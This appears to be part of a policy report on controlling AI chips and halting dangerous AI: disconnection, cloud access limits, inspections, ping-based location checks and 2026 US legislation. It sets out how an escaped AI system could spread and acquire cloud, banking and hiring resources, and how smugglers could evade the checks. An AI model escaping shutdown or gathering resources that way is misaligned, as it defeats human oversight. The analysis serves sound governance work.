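Physical disconnection works on any chip, including those already sold, so it is the only one of the four methods that an authority could use today. It works best when the people in the building cooperate. A licence is most useful against smugglers, because it can stop a chip whose location nobody knows.

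No column offers much protection against a hostile state, which may be able to steal the licence key or buy other chips even if it can't break the lock. For an AI system, the times don't include how long it takes someone to notice the problem.

### Measures that work on any chip

In the same paper on halting dangerous AI, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) grade possible measures by how ready the technology was in 2025. "High" means that no technical obstacle remains, "medium" that the measure would take significant effort to implement, and "low" that it has no working prototype.

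Data-centre-level restrictions, regular inspections, continuous monitoring of sites and tracking of chip shipments get a high grade. Gathering chips into a small number of registered data centres gets a medium grade. Controls built into the chips, location tracking by secure hardware and limits on personal computers get a low grade.

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* lists "chip kill-switches" among its examples of restrictions at data-centre level, which seems inconsistent with the low grade it gives controls inside chips. The term probably refers to switches that the site's operator or an inspector controls, such as a relay on each server's power supply. Such a switch works no matter what is inside the chip, but somebody has to guard it.

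#### Power and network connections

At a known site, officials can order the operator to shut the chips down or order the electricity company to disconnect the building. They may also have to deal with batteries and generators. Feldgoise and colleagues advise officials to identify the least disruptive action that would stop the incident, who controls it, and how to contact them. An up-to-date list of sites and night-time telephone numbers might save more time in an emergency than a faster switch.

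Disconnecting the network prevents a dangerous AI system from reaching other computers. Unlike cutting the power, it leaves the chips running, so investigators can examine what the system was doing. It is much less useful against a forbidden training run, which can continue offline.

MIRI's researchers think that shutting down a dangerous AI system is technically fairly simple if it is running only in data centres, which officials might find by tracing the system's internet addresses. The researchers say it is unclear whether anyone could shut down a system that has spread to personal computers. Their ideas for further research include turning off parts of the electricity grid, disabling electronics over a wide area with electromagnetic-pulse weapons, and using cyber weapons. The first two would also disrupt hospitals and water systems in the same area, and could easily do more harm than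 the AI system.

It would be better to keep an escaped AI system from spreading. MIRI's researchers suggest stronger identity checks on services it might use to get more resources, such as cloud computing, online banking and freelance hiring websites.

#### Cloud access

A company that rents chips never possesses them. The cloud provider can close the company's account within minutes, and other customers can keep using the same chips. Refusing access is therefore a better response than a kill switch to Chinese companies renting American chips abroad.

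The provider has to know who its customers are. Ansari rates identity checks by cloud providers as "near-term", and notes that the United States required its providers to verify foreign customers under a 2023 order that it revoked in January 2025. To bill customers, providers already record how many chips each one uses and for how long. Ansari describes a proposal for providers to issue warnings as a customer's total chip use approached a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's code or data.

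A customer can avoid the warning by splitting the work among several providers. If the threshold is 10 million chip-hours, a company that uses 4 million at each of three providers will exceed it by 2 million without any of them noticing. Regulators could catch this only if the providers shared their records and the customer used the same name with each.

Software can also help providers recognise AI training. According to Ansari, classifiers have identified it with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model from measurements such as power consumption and network traffic. But researchers got this result in cooperative conditions, and nobody has systematically tested whether customers could disguise their work.

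American rules are moving in this direction. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that in November 2026 the Commerce Department restricted sales of AI chips to outside data centres in countries under an American arms embargo, and required export licences for five other countries. Such a licence is legal permission to sell or provide something, not a signed file that a chip checks. Martin reports that Nvidia plans to apply the department's new rules on remote access to GPU servers worldwide. The rules matter particularly to companies operating in Malaysia and Singapore.

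#### Inspections and registered data centres

Inspectors can count chips and check serial numbers on any hardware, but they need to know where to go and the host government has to let them in. Gathering chips into registered data centres would make their work much easier. If a country's million AI chips were in 50 large sites instead of 5,000 smaller ones, an international body could afford to keep a permanent team at each. It could also treat any large group of chips outside those sites as a violation, without finding out what the chips were computing.

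Moving chips is expensive, though. Fifty sites would also be easier to attack than 5,000, and easier for a storm to disable. Some owners would have to hand their machines to a landlord they didn't trust. These are probably some of the reasons the measure needs "significant effort" even though each step is ordinary engineering.

MIRI's researchers also describe a moratorium on making new AI chips. They give a high grade to shutting down chip factories in a way that other countries can verify, for example from satellite images and electricity use. A moratorium would stop the number of uncovered chips from growing, but the chips already in use would keep working.

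#### Spare parts and updates

Manufacturers can refuse to repair or update diverted chips. This takes years to have much effect. Suppose that 5% of the chips in a smuggler's 10,000-chip cluster fail each year and the smuggler can't replace any of them. After three years the number still working would be:

10,000 × 0.95³ ≈ 8,600.

The smuggler can also repair some servers with parts from others and buy more parts on the grey market. Refusing updates might hurt more, because the cluster would gradually lose access to new software and security fixes.

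The same approach probably works better on chipmaking machines, which need regular servicing by their manufacturers. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes a proposed law, the MATCH Act, which would require companies such as the Dutch toolmaker ASML to get American permission to service restricted equipment in China. That could slow the production of Chinese chips that have no American kill switch.

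### Checking location by signal timing

All these measures are more effective when the authorities know where the chips are. In a signal-timing check, also called ping-based location verification, a trusted server in a known place sends the chip a nonce, which the chip signs with its private key and sends back. The server measures how long this takes. Because no signal can travel faster than light, the time sets an upper limit on the chip's distance from the server.

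Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre. The signal must travel both ways, so each millisecond of round-trip time allows for at most 100 kilometres between the chip and the server. A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 3 milliseconds must be within about 300 kilometres of it. It can't be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. A careful regulator would allow 150 kilometres per millisecond instead of 100, since radio signals travel faster through air than light does through fibre.

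Delays can make a chip look farther away than it is but never nearer. If a lawful chip in Kuala Lumpur takes 30 milliseconds to reply because the network is busy, the result doesn't rule out that the chip is in southern China. The server can repeat the test and use the fastest reply.

Location verification is accurate to about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best, according to a CSET figure in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). An unexplained delay of a third of a millisecond is enough to cause an error of that size. The method is accurate enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not to detect that a chip has moved to an unapproved company across town.

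A smuggler could defeat the test by copying the chip's private key to another device, or more simply avoid it by keeping the chip offline. If the chip went offline, the regulator would learn that it had stopped replying, but not where it had gone. Investigators could still ask the last registered owner to produce it.

Tavenner interviewed Jacob Feldgoise about CSET's comparison of ways to find chips, including inspections in person or by video, inventory software and satellite positioning. CSET judged that only physical inspections and signal timing met all four of its criteria, which were that a method be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. It then simulated more than 10 million scenarios with different assumptions about cost and smuggling. Signal timing found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections in every scenario.

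This one-sided result depends on the range of assumptions CSET chose to simulate, but it makes sense because a server can check a chip every day for much less than it costs to send an inspector abroad. Feldgoise still recommends inspections as a supplement, especially to follow up suspicious results, and says signal timing has serious limitations.

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool combines signal delays with other data from the server to assess whether a chip is at an authorised location, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). So software can already add location checks to existing chips, at least where the owner agrees to run it.

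### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act, which could make such checks compulsory, is meant to detect diverted chips. It wouldn't require a way to stop them, and at one stage the bill included wording to make that clear.

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version of the bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. The bill would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to allow "reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted", as far as is practicable with already feasible techniques.

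Despite its name, the mechanism can be outside the chip. It can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and periodic audits at the buyer's site would count. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, statements from companies and signal timing as the options. The Commerce Department would choose among them. If it chose statements from companies, the law would add little protection against a buyer willing to lie.

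The committee's wording also leaves out many existing chips. A chip that reached Malaysia in 2025 and stayed with the same owner would not have to meet the requirement, because nobody would be exporting or transferring it. Chips in the United States would not have to meet it either.

Rehman, a blogger with no legal training, objects that "periodic" inspections might be predictable, so owners could hide the evidence before inspectors arrived. The criticism is fair, because even random sampling of chips fails if the owner knows when to expect a visit and can borrow replacements for the day.

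#### The disagreement over feasibility

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group that includes Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America, Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had reacted to the technical proposals with "yeah, of course we can do this".

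Foster wants the bill to pass, Nvidia put nothing in writing, and the company didn't respond when the magazine asked for confirmation. But Nvidia already has a tool for location checks in wide use, which supports Foster's main point and makes it hard to call such checks infeasible.

The association's claim that they are untested is stronger. Fleet Intelligence has so far run mostly for customers who chose to use it, so there is little evidence of how it would perform against a smuggler trying to deceive it. CSET concluded that signal timing is secure enough to use, but it based this on an assessment, not on years of use against smugglers.

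#### The December 2026 defence bill

The act's best chance of becoming law is in the annual defence bill, the US House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). A senior House Republican released the bill's text on 8 December 2026. According to Shepardson and Freifeld's *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (2026), it contains new requirements for businesses to track their chips. The article also cites Chris McGuire, a former White House official, who says the bill would make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips. The article does not mention any power to turn chips off.

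On 9 December, The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) predicted that Congress would pass the bill within days. That seems likely, because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century and the leaders of both chambers had agreed to include the chip measures. But in 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, successfully lobbied to have the Gain AI Act, another chip measure, removed from that year's bill.

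The same defence bill includes the AI Overwatch Act, which would stop American companies from selling chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China for at least 18 months. Refusing a sale is a much simpler control than disabling a chip afterwards, because the seller still has the chip. Refusing sales to China does not stop smugglers from obtaining chips through other countries, so the bill also includes tracking.

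If tracking shows that a chip has gone missing, the government still has to deal with the people responsible. The Business Times reports that American prosecutors are investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, was involved in smuggling Nvidia products to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. A prosecution could lead to fines or prison and might deter other smugglers, but any chips already in China would keep working throughout the trial.

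### The kill-switch proposals of 2026

Some American policy measures do use the term "kill switch", including the AI Kill Switch Act, proposed in Congress, and an executive order that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, issued on 18 September 2026. Feldgoise and colleagues say these measures require ways to interrupt an AI system's operation quickly or restrict what it does in an emergency. Some would let government officials order a shutdown.

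The AI Kill Switch Act was still a proposal when Feldgoise and colleagues wrote about it in November. Proposals of this kind, including the plan to give the Department of Homeland Security shutdown powers, mainly concern companies that develop or run AI systems. These companies could comply without any special mechanism in the chips.

California's order is meant to speed up independent oversight of AI and "advance the creation" of a kill switch. A governor's executive order generally directs state agencies and can't give private companies new duties without a law behind it. California's order might later lead to rules for AI developers in the state, but it wouldn't by itself make Nvidia change its chips.

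The operator of a data centre could still carry out a shutdown order by disconnecting some of the chips. This would work with existing hardware, as long as the operator was willing to obey and knew which chips the AI system was using.
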